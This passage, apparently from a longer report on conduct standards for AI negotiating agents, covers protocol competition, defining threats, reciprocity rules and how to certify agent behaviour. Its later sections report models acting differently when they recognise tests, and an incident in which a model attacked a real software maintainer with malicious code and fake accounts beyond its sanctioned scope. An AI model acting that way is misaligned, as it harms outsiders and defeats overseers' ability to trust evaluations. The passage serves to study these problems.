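Urpelainen (2009), in *All or Nothing*, argues that when a blended standard would work worse than either original, both sides may prefer a lottery. In the format table, tossing a coin between A and B gives each company 3.5 on average. Urpelainen notes that the parties must be able to commit to accepting the result. The company that loses the toss has no reason to use its preferred format alone, but it may well demand another toss.

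Companies are now having this kind of fight over shopping agents. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) says that developers previously had to connect every AI assistant to every shop individually. For 10 assistants and 1,000 shops, that would take 10,000 connections. With a shared protocol, each assistant and shop would need only one, or 1,010 in total. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is meant to be that protocol. It competes with OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol, although *Shopping Protocols for AI Agents* notes that the two can work side by side.

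In April 2026, Universal Commerce Protocol (2026) announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe had joined the council that steers the protocol (UCP). Some of the new members had previously taken conflicting positions on how open such systems should be, according to PPC Land (2026). PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. Two more protocols, Poppy and PACT, launched on the same day, both to address whether a customer has authorized an agent, according to poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026).

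Having several formats does less damage if agents can support more than one. An A2A card can already list three ways to carry the same messages, and Farrell and Simcoe describe converters as a way to connect systems without agreeing on a common standard. But a dominant company may not want to be compatible. When Atari built a converter so that its customers could play Nintendo's games, Nintendo blocked it by asserting intellectual property in an encryption chip. The game in the first table doesn't describe a company in Nintendo's position, because such a company gains by keeping its customers separate.

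A self-enforcing format also doesn't necessarily get adopted without help. Rijo put the number of sites that had adopted UCP at just 26 in September. Holznagel and Werle described the same difficulty in 2004 with IPv6, a newer version of the Internet's addressing system. The industry agreed that it needed IPv6, but equipment makers were waiting for users to get the new addresses, and users were waiting for products that made the addresses worth having. In game theory terms, the old format was also an equilibrium, so self-enforcement kept everyone using it. The European Commission stepped in to promote the switch.

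The move to TCP/IP, the Internet's basic set of protocols, was easier because the US Department of Defense owned the network and ordered the change in 1982. A format may therefore need the backing of an authority at first, even if it needs no enforcement later. A voluntary body can partly substitute for that authority by persuading companies that others will adopt its format. Farrell and Simcoe cite a model in which committees achieve compatibility more often than market battles do, but take longer.

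### Honest claims about capability

One of the main purposes of an agent protocol is to let agents advertise what they can do. Some false claims hurt the company that makes them. If the supplier's card lists gRPC but the sales agent can't use it, the manufacturer's messages may fail and the supplier may lose the order, so both companies want the card to be accurate on this point.

But a supplier whose factory always takes four weeks can gain by advertising delivery in two. The earlier date is worth another $6 a housing to the manufacturer, so the lie could bring in up to $6,000 more on the order, without any overtime. Honest advertising is self-enforcing only if the manufacturer is likely to detect a lie and the supplier wants its future business. Otherwise, suppliers face a prisoner's dilemma in which each can gain by lying, but if enough of them do, clients will stop believing the cards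 and honest suppliers will suffer too.

Under the test for formats, a duty to describe capabilities honestly is a behavioral commitment, because it rules out strategies that depend on lying about capabilities. But a standards body that writes a message format can't easily leave this duty out, because the format's capability fields are of little use without it.

Even a pure format rule can give companies a reason to cheat. For example, A2A could require servers to keep every message in a task's history. This would be a pure format rule, because an agent could obey it while following any strategy. But if the supplier's sales agent has just threatened to cut off spare parts, the supplier would benefit from deleting that message.

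Incentives can also change after a format becomes popular. Holznagel and Werle explain that domain names began as memorable names for computers. Once names ending in ".com" became valuable brands, companies found that somebody else had already registered the names they wanted. Assigning names now meant dividing up a scarce resource, and ICANN, the private body in charge, needed a procedure for settling disputes. It got its authority from the US government. A registry of AI agents could face similar disputes if a good name or a high place in the listings brought in customers.

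### Division rules can enforce themselves

A rule for dividing gains is a rule of conduct, but it doesn't have to involve a prisoner's dilemma. In the sealed exchange for four-week delivery, the even split of $90 is one of many equilibrium prices. An agent that knows the other's demand does best by accepting the remainder, so nobody needs to punish a breach.

The reasoning is the same as in the format table, and a voluntary body could again help by publishing a rule that leads each side to expect the other to follow it. But a rule that gave the supplier nine-tenths of the gain could also be self-enforcing, so the companies would have good reason to fight over which rule the standard contained. They fight over formats too, but here the rule directly determines who gets the money.

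The rule is also more fragile if it depends on private information. To split the gain evenly, the agents have to know both companies' limits. The purchasing agent could invent a rival bid of $90, which would move the even split from $90 to $85 and save the manufacturer $5,000. The division is self-enforcing once both sides expect the same price, but calculating that price requires honest reporting, which isn't self-enforcing. A rule based on a public price would leave less room for lying, but the manufacturer or the supplier might not be able to accept that price.

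### Bargaining first, enforcement second

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argues that nearly all agreements between states involve a coordination problem followed by a prisoner's dilemma, so it is a mistake to ask which of the two a problem is. The states first have to choose among several agreements that would each be better than none, and they disagree about which is best. Then, in most cases, they have to stop each other from cheating on the one they chose. He mentions air traffic guidelines as one of the few agreements that may largely enforce themselves.

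In Fearon's model, two deals are available and each side prefers a different one. Both hold out, though waiting hurts them both, until one gives in. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a breach goes unnoticed for a certain time and ends cooperation for good once it is discovered.

A numerical example shows how the two stages interact. Cooperation is worth 1 a day in total, and either deal gives one side 0.75 and the other 0.25. Each side loses 0.5 a day while they are not cooperating. A cheater gets 1.5 a day until its partner notices. Both sides discount the future by 1% a day.

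The side with the worse deal is the more tempted to cheat. In Fearon's formula, it stays honest if

*r*Δ ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*)/(*a* − *z*)]

where *r* is the discount rate, Δ the time before a breach comes to light, *a* the daily payoff from cheating, *c* the daily cost of not cooperating and *z* this side's share. With these numbers the right-hand side is ln(2/1.25), or 0.47, so the deal holds if breaches come to light within 47 days. An equal split would hold with a delay of up to 69 days. A lopsided deal therefore needs faster monitoring, which a body that favors one side's interests ought to take into account.

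The two sides first have to choose a deal. If neither gives in at once, the model predicts that they will hold out for an average of 33 days. If both are more patient and discount the future by only 0.1% a day, the lopsided deal will hold even if a breach goes unnoticed for 470 days, but the expected holdout rises to 333 days. Patience makes a deal easier to enforce, but it also makes a deal harder to reach because the better deal is worth more.

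The same problem could affect committees that write formats. A company that expects a format to last for decades has more reason to hold out for its own. Urpelainen recommends agreeing early, before incompatible systems become hard to change. In his study of chemical regulation, countries agreed to accept each other's test data but failed to agree to do the same for companies' notices about making and selling chemicals. He attributes the difference to how incompatible national institutions had already become.

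Fearon also points out that parties have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal they don't expect to hold. They may refuse to compromise, or they may concede everything because they don't intend to comply. A committee could therefore agree quickly on a ban on threats because none of its members expected to have to obey it. A long argument over the wording might be a better sign that the members expected the ban to apply to them in practice.

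### What survives of the argument

Whether a rule is a format and whether it enforces itself turn out to be separate questions:

| | Self-enforcing | Not self-enforcing |
|---|---|---|
| **Format** | Using the same message format as the counterpart | Filling in the capability fields honestly |
| **Conduct** | Splitting gains at a price both sides expect | Keeping a promise in a one-off deal |

The honesty requirement is grouped with the format standards because the capability fields depend on it, although strictly it is a rule about conduct. The promise could hold without enforcement if the companies expected to keep dealing with each other and were likely enough to detect a breach. Slowing down when a network is congested initially needs enforcement, since each sender would rather that others slowed down.

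A voluntary body can't punish anyone, so it has to rely on companies wanting to follow its rules, at least once they expect others to do so. Formats usually meet that condition after enough companies have adopted them, which makes them easier for such a body to set. Some rules of conduct meet it too, including a division rule based on public information and, between regular partners, a duty to deliver on time. The lack of enforcement power is therefore not a reason for a voluntary body to avoid rules of conduct altogether, but publishing a standard isn't enough where breaking it is profitable, hard to detect and happens between companies that may never deal with each other again.

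## Writing a rule of conduct precisely enough to apply

Few companies would oppose the rule "Agents shall not threaten," but an auditor who has to apply it needs to know which messages count as threats. For example, a sales agent might write, "If we can't agree on $98, we will have to review our other business with you." Deciding whether that is a threat requires a definition of one, whereas a program can check whether a task ID exists without any theory of what tasks are for.

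### A definition in three clauses

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling treated a threat as a statement that, if the other side doesn't comply, the speaker will do something it would rather not do. He wanted to explain when anyone would believe such a statement. In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked when pressure amounts to coercion. In his account, a threat makes the consequences of refusing worse than a baseline, which is what they would have been in the normal course of events. According to Anderson's *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (2010), most later philosophers have followed Nozick's approach.

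Together, the two accounts give a workable definition. An agent threatens its counterpart if:

1. it announces, openly or by implication, that it or its principal will do X unless the counterpart does what it asks;
2. X would leave the counterpart worse off than a baseline; and
3. when the time came, its principal would rather not do X, apart from wanting others to believe it in future.

The threat to cut off spare parts meets all three clauses. Carrying it out would cost the supplier $10,000 in lost sales and the manufacturer $50,000.

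The first clause excludes harm without a demand. A supplier that stops shipping parts without notice may do a lot of damage, but it hasn't threatened anyone. Neither has a supplier that announces it will leave the spare-parts business in March whatever happens.

The second clause excludes offers. "Order by Friday and we'll deliver two weeks early" sets a condition, but a manufacturer that refuses is no worse off than before.

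The third clause excludes warnings. Suppose the supplier makes housings and spare parts on the same casting line, and only the housing orders keep that line open. "If you buy elsewhere, we'll have to stop making your parts" then describes what the supplier would do anyway, and the manufacturer is better off knowing it. The clause doesn't exclude bluffs, because a supplier that never meant to cut off the parts would rather not do so.

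The third clause is the hardest to apply because it depends on the supplier's private accounts. It also has a gap, because a supplier that could sell the same parts to someone else at a higher price would lose nothing by cutting off the manufacturer, so its demand would count as a warning. But dropping the clause would ban useful warnings. A drafter could instead shift the burden of proof by requiring a company that announces a harmful act to show a business reason unrelated to the negotiation. An auditor can examine that reason more easily than an agent's preferences.

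### Hard cases from the purchase

The second clause still needs a baseline, and there are at least three candidates. The *no-talks* baseline is what the counterpart would have if this negotiation had never started. The *normal-course* baseline is what the counterpart could expect from the speaker, given their usual dealings. The *entitlement* baseline is what the counterpart has a right to under contract and law. The table shows whether each act would leave the counterpart worse off.

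| Message | No talks | Normal course | Entitlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier: "Pay $98 or we stop selling you spare parts" | Yes | Yes | Only if a contract guarantees the parts |
| Supplier: "Pay $98 or we end the talks" | No | Yes, if it has sold the manufacturer housings for years | No |
| Manufacturer: "Come down to $90 or we buy from your rival" | No | Yes, if it is a regular customer | No |
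| Manufacturer: "Come down to $90 or we post a truthful review of last month's late delivery" | Yes, unless it would have posted the review anyway | Yes, unless it reviews every late delivery | No |
| Manufacturer: "Come down to $90 or we report your illegal waste dumping" | Yes, unless it would have reported it anyway | Yes, unless it reports every breach it finds | No |

Walking away and buying from a rival are ordinary haggling, but both can satisfy the first and third clauses. For example, a supplier that would accept $82 for two-week delivery would much rather sell at $94 than end the talks. The message is allowed only because of the second clause, and under the normal-course baseline that clause does not protect long-standing partners.

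The entitlement baseline permits a manufacturer to threaten to report a supplier's illegal dumping unless the supplier lowers its price, because the supplier has no right to the manufacturer's silence. Reporting the dumping and asking for a lower price are both lawful, but many legal systems punish the combination as blackmail. A committee would probably want to ban the threat too, because if the supplier pays for silence, the dumping continues to harm the people living nearby. The simplest solution is a separate rule that agents shall not trade silence about a legal breach for commercial terms.

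The first clause should also cover acts that the speaker gets someone else to perform. Suppose the sales agent tells the manufacturer, "If you buy from the other foundry, customs will probably hold up the shipment." If this prediction is true, it helps the manufacturer, and if the agent made it up, a rule against lying covers it. But if the supplier plans to cause the delay by sending customs a false tip, it is announcing its own act.

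### What the choice of baseline is worth

The entitlement baseline seems attractive because it protects haggling and truthful reviews. It also permits "pay last month's invoice or we'll sue", which the no-talks baseline might forbid. A standard would need to allow that message, since companies depend on courts to enforce their contracts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists punishing people who break agreements as an accepted use of state coercion, on the ground that it makes private cooperation possible. But the entitlement baseline also permits the spare-parts threat, unless the manufacturer has a contract for spare parts.

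That permission has a price. With the companies' limits of $82 and $106 for two-week delivery, an even split gives $94. If the supplier may threaten the parts, and both sides expect it to follow through, failed talks cost the manufacturer $50 a housing and the supplier $10. A price *p* now splits the gains evenly when

(106 − *p*) + 50 = (*p* − 82) + 10

which gives $114. The manufacturer would pay $20,000 more for the same housings because of how a committee defined "worse off".

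The normal-course baseline can likewise favor either side. If the supplier has charged $84 for years and another customer now offers $95, "pay $95 or we'll sell elsewhere" leaves the manufacturer worse off than usual, so a ban on threats would force the supplier to keep selling at $84. According to *Coercion* (2026), a university ethics handout, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt raised this objection to Nozick, arguing that a merchant who raises his prices is making a poorer offer, not a threat. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which leaves out the speaker's contribution. On a simple reading, that would permit the spare-parts threat, because without the supplier there would be no spare parts.

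Other proposals also have problems. Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* mentions philosophers who object to a baseline built only on prior rights and want it to reflect what would maximize utility as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* describes an account under which Smith coerces Jones, who strongly disapproves of television, by offering to stop watching it for money. Under that account, a supplier that asked for a fee to stop selling to the manufacturer's competitor would presumably be coercing the manufacturer too.

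The notes also report Alan Wertheimer's view that several baselines are useful and the choice depends on what is at issue. His view fits the purchase best. A committee could use the entitlement baseline for lawsuits and reviews, the no-talks baseline for walking away, and the normal-course baseline for supplies that the counterpart can't replace. It would have to write those choices into the standard, and buyers and sellers would know what each one was worth to them.

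A standard could instead focus on the speaker. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* contrasts accounts of coercion that focus on how the target's situation changes with accounts that focus on the coercer. A standard of the second type might apply only to a company that controls something its counterpart urgently needs and can't buy elsewhere. That wouldn't restrict most haggling, but somebody would have to decide which companies have that much power.

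### Withholding, retaliation and cycles of reprisal

A rule on reciprocity also needs a baseline. Suppose a standard lets an agent withhold cooperation after a breach but forbids retaliation, and the supplier delivers late. The manufacturer can order its next batch elsewhere or refuse to pay in advance, and both steps protect it from another late delivery. Canceling an unrelated contract that was going well gives it no such protection, so most people would call that retaliation. Paying the current invoice late is less clear, because it gives the manufacturer some security but withholds money the supplier is owed.

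A drafter could define retaliation as taking away something the counterpart is entitled to. The manufacturer could then end a ten-year relationship over one late truck without it counting as retaliation. The drafter could instead define it as doing more harm than self-protection requires, but then an auditor has to judge how much protection was necessary.

Even a modest rule of replying in kind can go wrong after an accident. In this example, each company copies what the other did the month before. As in the earlier table, each company gets a monthly payoff of 3 if both keep the deal and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and its partner gets 0.

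A storm delays January's delivery. The manufacturer responds by paying late in February, while the supplier copies January's prompt payment and delivers on time. In March the supplier copies the late payment and delivers late, while the manufacturer pays on time. They keep alternating, so each averages 2.5 a month instead of 3. Then a bank failure delays a payment that should have been on time. Both companies are now in breach in the same month, so each keeps copying the other's breach and gets 1 a month from then on.

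Forgiving some breaches ends the cycle of reprisals, but too much forgiveness invites cheating. Let *g* be the chance that a company overlooks a breach. A cheater gains 2 at once but gets 0 instead of 3 the next month if its partner retaliates. Ignoring discounting, cheating brings no net gain if 3(1 − *g*) ≥ 2, so a company can forgive at most one breach in three. At that rate, an accident leads to two reprisals on average instead of an endless series.

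The standard could also state that a proportionate reply to a breach is not itself a breach. The storm would then lead to one late payment, which the supplier would accept before delivering on time again. This works only if both agents agree on who broke the deal first and whether the reply was proportionate. A2A can leave the two companies with different records of the same negotiation, so their agents might not agree on either.

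### Three ways to draft the same rule

A committee that wanted to stop the spare-parts threat could write any of these:

- *An agent shall not make the supply of spare parts conditional on the terms of another order.*
- *No negotiation shall leave a party worse off than if it had not taken part.*
- *Agents shall bargain in good faith and shall not exploit a counterpart's dependence.*

The first rule bans a listed act. An auditor can apply it by reading the messages, and a developer can build an agent to obey it. But a supplier can get around it with a threat that isn't listed, such as ending warranty repairs, so the list will keep growing. The rule also bans harmless deals, such as 10% off spare parts with every order of 1,000 housings.

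The second rule requires an outcome, which is closer to the WTO code's preference for performance over design. It covers threats that nobody thought to list, but it misses some that succeed. If a threat pushes the price from $94 to $105, the manufacturer still gains $1 per housing compared with buying elsewhere, so the supplier has complied. The supplier can also break the rule when nobody has misbehaved, because the manufacturer may end up worse off if its own customers cancel after it has signed the order. An auditor would need both companies' private figures to tell these situations apart.

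The third rule states a principle and leaves its application to judgment. It would forbid both the threat over warranty repairs and the $105 price, and it could allow the discount. But the companies can't be sure in advance what it forbids, and two judges may read it differently. How much they would differ can partly be tested, because AI developers already use long documents of this kind.

### What developers tell their models about other agents

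OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how each company wants its models to behave. Both leave a lot to the model's judgment, but Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, contrasts them in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), describing OpenAI's text as principles and rules of action and Anthropic's as an account of character and virtue.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The Spec now rests on five values: models should stay faithful to what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, help people decide for themselves, and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to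 the people a model's actions affect and following relevant social and professional norms. A purchasing agent could reasonably infer that it shouldn't extort money, but it would have to work out for itself which hard bargains those norms permit.

Two other changes apply more directly to agents. Mowshowitz reports a new note that a model should not get around a restriction by delegating, so an agent that isn't allowed to make a threat shouldn't ask another agent to make it. The list of risks now also includes manipulation by third parties, which would cover a supplier's agent that hides instructions in its messages.

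The *Model Spec* ranks its principles by authority, and users can explicitly override those at user level. According to Mowshowitz, the October revision moved the principle on controlling and communicating side effects down to user level. If harm to the supplier counts as a side effect, the manufacturer can tell its agent to ignore it. A safeguard that the agent's own principal can switch off gives the counterpart little protection. Users can't override the root level, which still covers violations of applicable law, so an agent should refuse to make a threat that amounts to criminal extortion. Under the previous year's text (OpenAI, 2025), models similarly had to obey users and developers except in specific categories of harmful instructions.

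Anthropic explicitly addresses other agents in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Claude should be honest and considerate toward a human on the other side of a negotiation, but it doesn't represent that person's interests. It should be courteous to AI agents that are not its principals "if they maintain basic courtesy also" (a sentence reproduced in *Claude's constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*). Claude doesn't have to follow these agents' instructions and should use context to decide how to treat them.

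This commitment is conditional, which raises the problems of threats and reciprocity. The sales agent can phrase its threat politely, and it is unclear from the text whether a polite threat counts as basic courtesy. Two agents that are each courteous only to courteous counterparts could also stop being courteous to each other after one message that seemed rude.

Each developer wrote its text for its own models. The *Model Spec*'s ranking resolves many conflicts among the instructions one agent receives, but it does not apply to an agent built on Claude. Two agents could follow their developers' texts and still disagree about whether a threat had taken place.

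### How much judgment varies

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests on which model specifications give unclear guidance. They started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that set the paired values against each other. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and their answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of about 300,000.

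The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against the *Model Spec* of the time. Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each received the whole text and classified the answers, and the majority classification stood. In 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios, all five models passed in 76.1% and all five failed in 1.1%. In scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly with one another, those shares were 17.9% and 5.1%.

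The disagreements among the judges matter more for anyone drafting a rule about good faith. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48.1% of 5,000 answers, Gemini in 36.5% and o3 in 35.5%. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42.

In one case, a user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang, and the model refused. Gemini judged the refusal compliant, based on a passage in the text that lets a model push back against requests that harm the user's own interests. Claude judged it a violation, based on another passage that lets users have their own material transformed.

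If judges split like that over threats, the verdict on roughly a quarter to a third of messages would depend on which judge read them. That share is probably too high for routine purchases, because Zhang and colleagues designed their scenarios to be difficult and the judges were 2025 models. It may be about right for messages that companies dispute.

Differences between models don't prove that the text is at fault, because the models may have been trained differently. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) examined the text itself. They split the August 2026 *Model Spec* into 405 rules, grouped related rules of equal authority, and had Claude Opus 5 look for pairs where no answer could satisfy both rules. For each pair, it had to describe a concrete situation in which the rules conflicted and show that nothing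 else in the text resolved the conflict. It reported 13 candidates, and two human reviewers confirmed five.

One confirmed conflict arises when a developer's software asks for only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". One passage calls for the output without comment, and another calls for pointing out false premises. Another of the five looks weaker. When a parent wants reassurance after putting a child at risk, one passage permits polite reassurance and another forbids flattery, but a model can comply with both by not reassuring the parent.

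Five conflicts among 405 rules is not many. The search covered only rules of equal authority and may have missed some conflicts, but the low count suggests that contradiction is a smaller problem for long texts than vagueness. A committee still can't review its rules one at a time, because rules that are sensible separately can conflict. For example, "Answer your counterpart's questions" and "keep your principal's limit confidential" conflict when the sales agent asks whether $94 is the most the manufacturer would pay.

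Models also fail to follow texts that are clear enough to score. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers with 2,360 prompts and used language models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's text, with lower scores on political manipulation and regulated advice. Both models are now old, but OpenAI still acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

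All of these studies tested or analyzed responses to requests, not two agents bargaining over money, but their methods would carry over. Before publishing a ban on threats, a committee could generate thousands of negotiating messages, have several models apply the draft to them, and add definitions or examples wherever the models disagree. That should settle many disagreements about wording, but not whether a customer without a contract may count on its spare parts, because the supplier and the manufacturer both understand the words and want different answers.

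## Testing and certifying conduct

Suppose a committee has adopted the narrowest of the three drafts: *an agent shall not make the supply of spare parts conditional on the terms of another order.* The supplier claims its sales agent obeys this rule, and the manufacturer wants evidence.

A single malformed message shows that an agent has failed to follow a message format. Passing a format test is also informative, because ordinary code usually responds to the same input in the same way. A single threat would also show that a sales agent has broken a rule against threats, but a negotiation without threats proves much less. The rule covers every conversation history that could arise, and a language model can reply differently to the same history.

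### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose a tester runs *n* independent negotiations and sees no threats. If the agent makes a threat with probability *p* in each negotiation, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the tester can rule out any *p* for which that chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper bound on *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

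If an agent makes no threats in 3,000 trials, the upper bound on its threat rate is 0.1%, so it could still make 1,000 threats in a million similar negotiations. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million trials without a threat. A single threat in the original 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 1,600 in a million.

A threat rate of at most 0.1% may be good enough for routine purchases. If a threat raises the price from $94 to $114 and so costs the manufacturer $20,000, the expected loss is at most $20 on an order of $94,000. But this estimate holds only if real purchases are similar to the tests. Suppose the sales agent makes threats only when a buyer mentions that its assembly line has stopped, and this comes up in one test in 10,000. A run of 3,000 tests would have a 74% chance of missing the problem, and in a shortage many real buyers might mention a stopped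 line.

Counterparts can also look for gaps. A purchasing agent that forgives a third of late deliveries on average might forgive every one blamed on a storm. A supplier that discovers this can deliver late whenever it likes by blaming a storm. People already put a lot of effort into finding what works on these agents. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which participants kept refining their agents' prompts over about 120,000 negotiations. Liang and Xu cite a 2026 study of 182,812 negotiations, with prompts by 286 people, which found that prompt strategy was a central driver of results.

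### What negotiation experiments measure

Many experiments on negotiating agents are too small to detect rare misconduct. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested two models in a sealed auction where honest bidding is the best strategy. One model bid its exact value in only one of 30 trials, although its bids were close to honest and the right bidder still won every time. The other bid its exact value in all 30, but a sample that small can't rule out dishonest bids in almost 10% of auctions.

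They also compared free conversation with a structured bargaining protocol. The protocol raised the share of negotiations that reached agreement from about 97% to 100% for one model and from 93.3% to 100% for the other. Each condition had 30 trials, so the difference was one negotiation for the first model and two for the second.

An agent's results also depend on its counterpart. When Liang and Xu paired the strongest models from different companies, swapping the buyer and seller roles shifted the division of gains by 7 to 18 percentage points. Google's model captured 67% of the gains as a buyer, while Alibaba's kept only 27% as a seller, despite being highly capable. A tester who uses only one company's agents as counterparts may therefore learn little about how the sales agent treats other companies' agents. A standard would need a varied panel of counterparts, replaced as new models appear.

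Good results don't establish good conduct either, so a test of conduct has to examine an agent's moves as well as the final price. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that language-model agents captured 62% of the available gains in a multiplayer trading game and people captured 59%. But GPT-4o, one of the two models tested, used very different strategies from the human players. Those models are old, but two newer agents could also earn the same amount while one bluffs and the other doesn't.

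### Commitments that nobody triggers

Random trials are even less useful for a conditional commitment. Suppose the purchasing agent has promised to answer a breach with only one proportionate step. If counterparts commit a breach in one negotiation in 200, 3,000 trials will include about 15 breaches. Proportionate answers to all 15 would still be consistent with an agent that overreacts to 18% of breaches.

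Real dealings may provide no evidence of whether an agent would keep a commitment, especially if the commitment works. A supplier that expects the manufacturer to withhold payment after a late delivery has a reason to deliver on time. The log then shows only prompt deliveries and payments, and the manufacturer's agent never has to withhold payment as it promised.

A tester can stage breaches more easily with software agents than with people. The tester can copy an agent, return to any point in a negotiation, change one fact and continue. In the pump purchase, the tester could insert a late delivery and run the next month 1,000 times. The same method could help with safe Pareto improvements, where the manufacturer needs to know whether the sales agent would have demanded $98 or $104 without a fallback. But the supplier would have to hand over a copy of the agent it really uses, and the copy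 would have to behave as if the negotiation were real.

### Agents that recognize tests

Language models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of AI activity, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Among the closed models, each company's newest did best. These scores measure whether a model can recognize a test when asked, and a model with a high score might still behave the same way in tests and real use.

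Some models behave differently when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. Adding one line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls it tentative.

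Anthropic's own audits suggest the same thing, but they don't establish how large the effect is. In 43% of its audit records for Mythos 5.2, the model's awareness of being tested seems to have shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes these figures from the company's report on the model and objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

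*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. A sales agent that mistook a test of its conduct for a test of its bargaining skill might make threats it would never make to a customer.

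According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would be unreliable. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls test awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". It also cites an experiment in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activity during a test so that the model behaved as it did with real users. A certifier could try this only if the developer gave it access to the model's internals.

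The opposite mistake, taking a real person for part of a test, can do more damage. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked an outsider during a cybersecurity exercise in July. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. No harm resulted. Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the maintainer was simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people or organizations.

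Simple confusion doesn't fully explain the behavior. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) added up to 16 facts to the model's summary of its work from just before the attack. The facts suggested that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. The researchers then let the model continue with simulated tools, and separately asked it about the situation. With about four facts added, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet when it continued the work with all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs, a small sample consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 31%.

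Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since only three models showed a clear gap when the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real. Still, a certifier can't replace a test of the sales agent's conduct with a questionnaire, because an agent could explain perfectly why threats are wrong and then threaten the next buyer.

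The best way to keep an agent from recognizing a test may be to make real purchases. A2A reveals little about a client, so a tester checking a supplier's honesty could approach its sales agent as an ordinary buyer. The tester would have to place some real orders, both to avoid being noticed and to avoid lying to the supplier.

### When the certified agent changes

A test result applies only to the agent as it was when tested. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Among Anthropic's, it fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), based on tests of Astra before its public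 release, had reported the increase among OpenAI's models in September. A certifier who relied on the results for GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5 would have badly underestimated Astra's rate and overestimated Mythos 5.1's.

Test recognition makes both trends harder to interpret. Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have thought that nothing it did was real. Anthropic's newer models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their alignment was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement comes from that suspicion.

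New tools can change an agent's conduct even if the model stays the same. When Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack, it usually gave a practical obstacle as the reason, such as being unable to open an email account. An agent like that could pass a test when it had no email account and fail once its principal connected one. Liang and Xu found that a new prompt can also change how an agent bargains.

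A supplier that updates its model four times a year and uses 20 different prompts for its product lines has 80 configurations to test. At 3,000 trials each, that makes 240,000 negotiations a year. A large vendor could afford this, since the negotiations can run automatically, but a small foundry probably couldn't. The foundry would do better to buy a standard agent whose vendor had paid for the tests, and use it without changing the prompt.

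### Testing a surrogate goal

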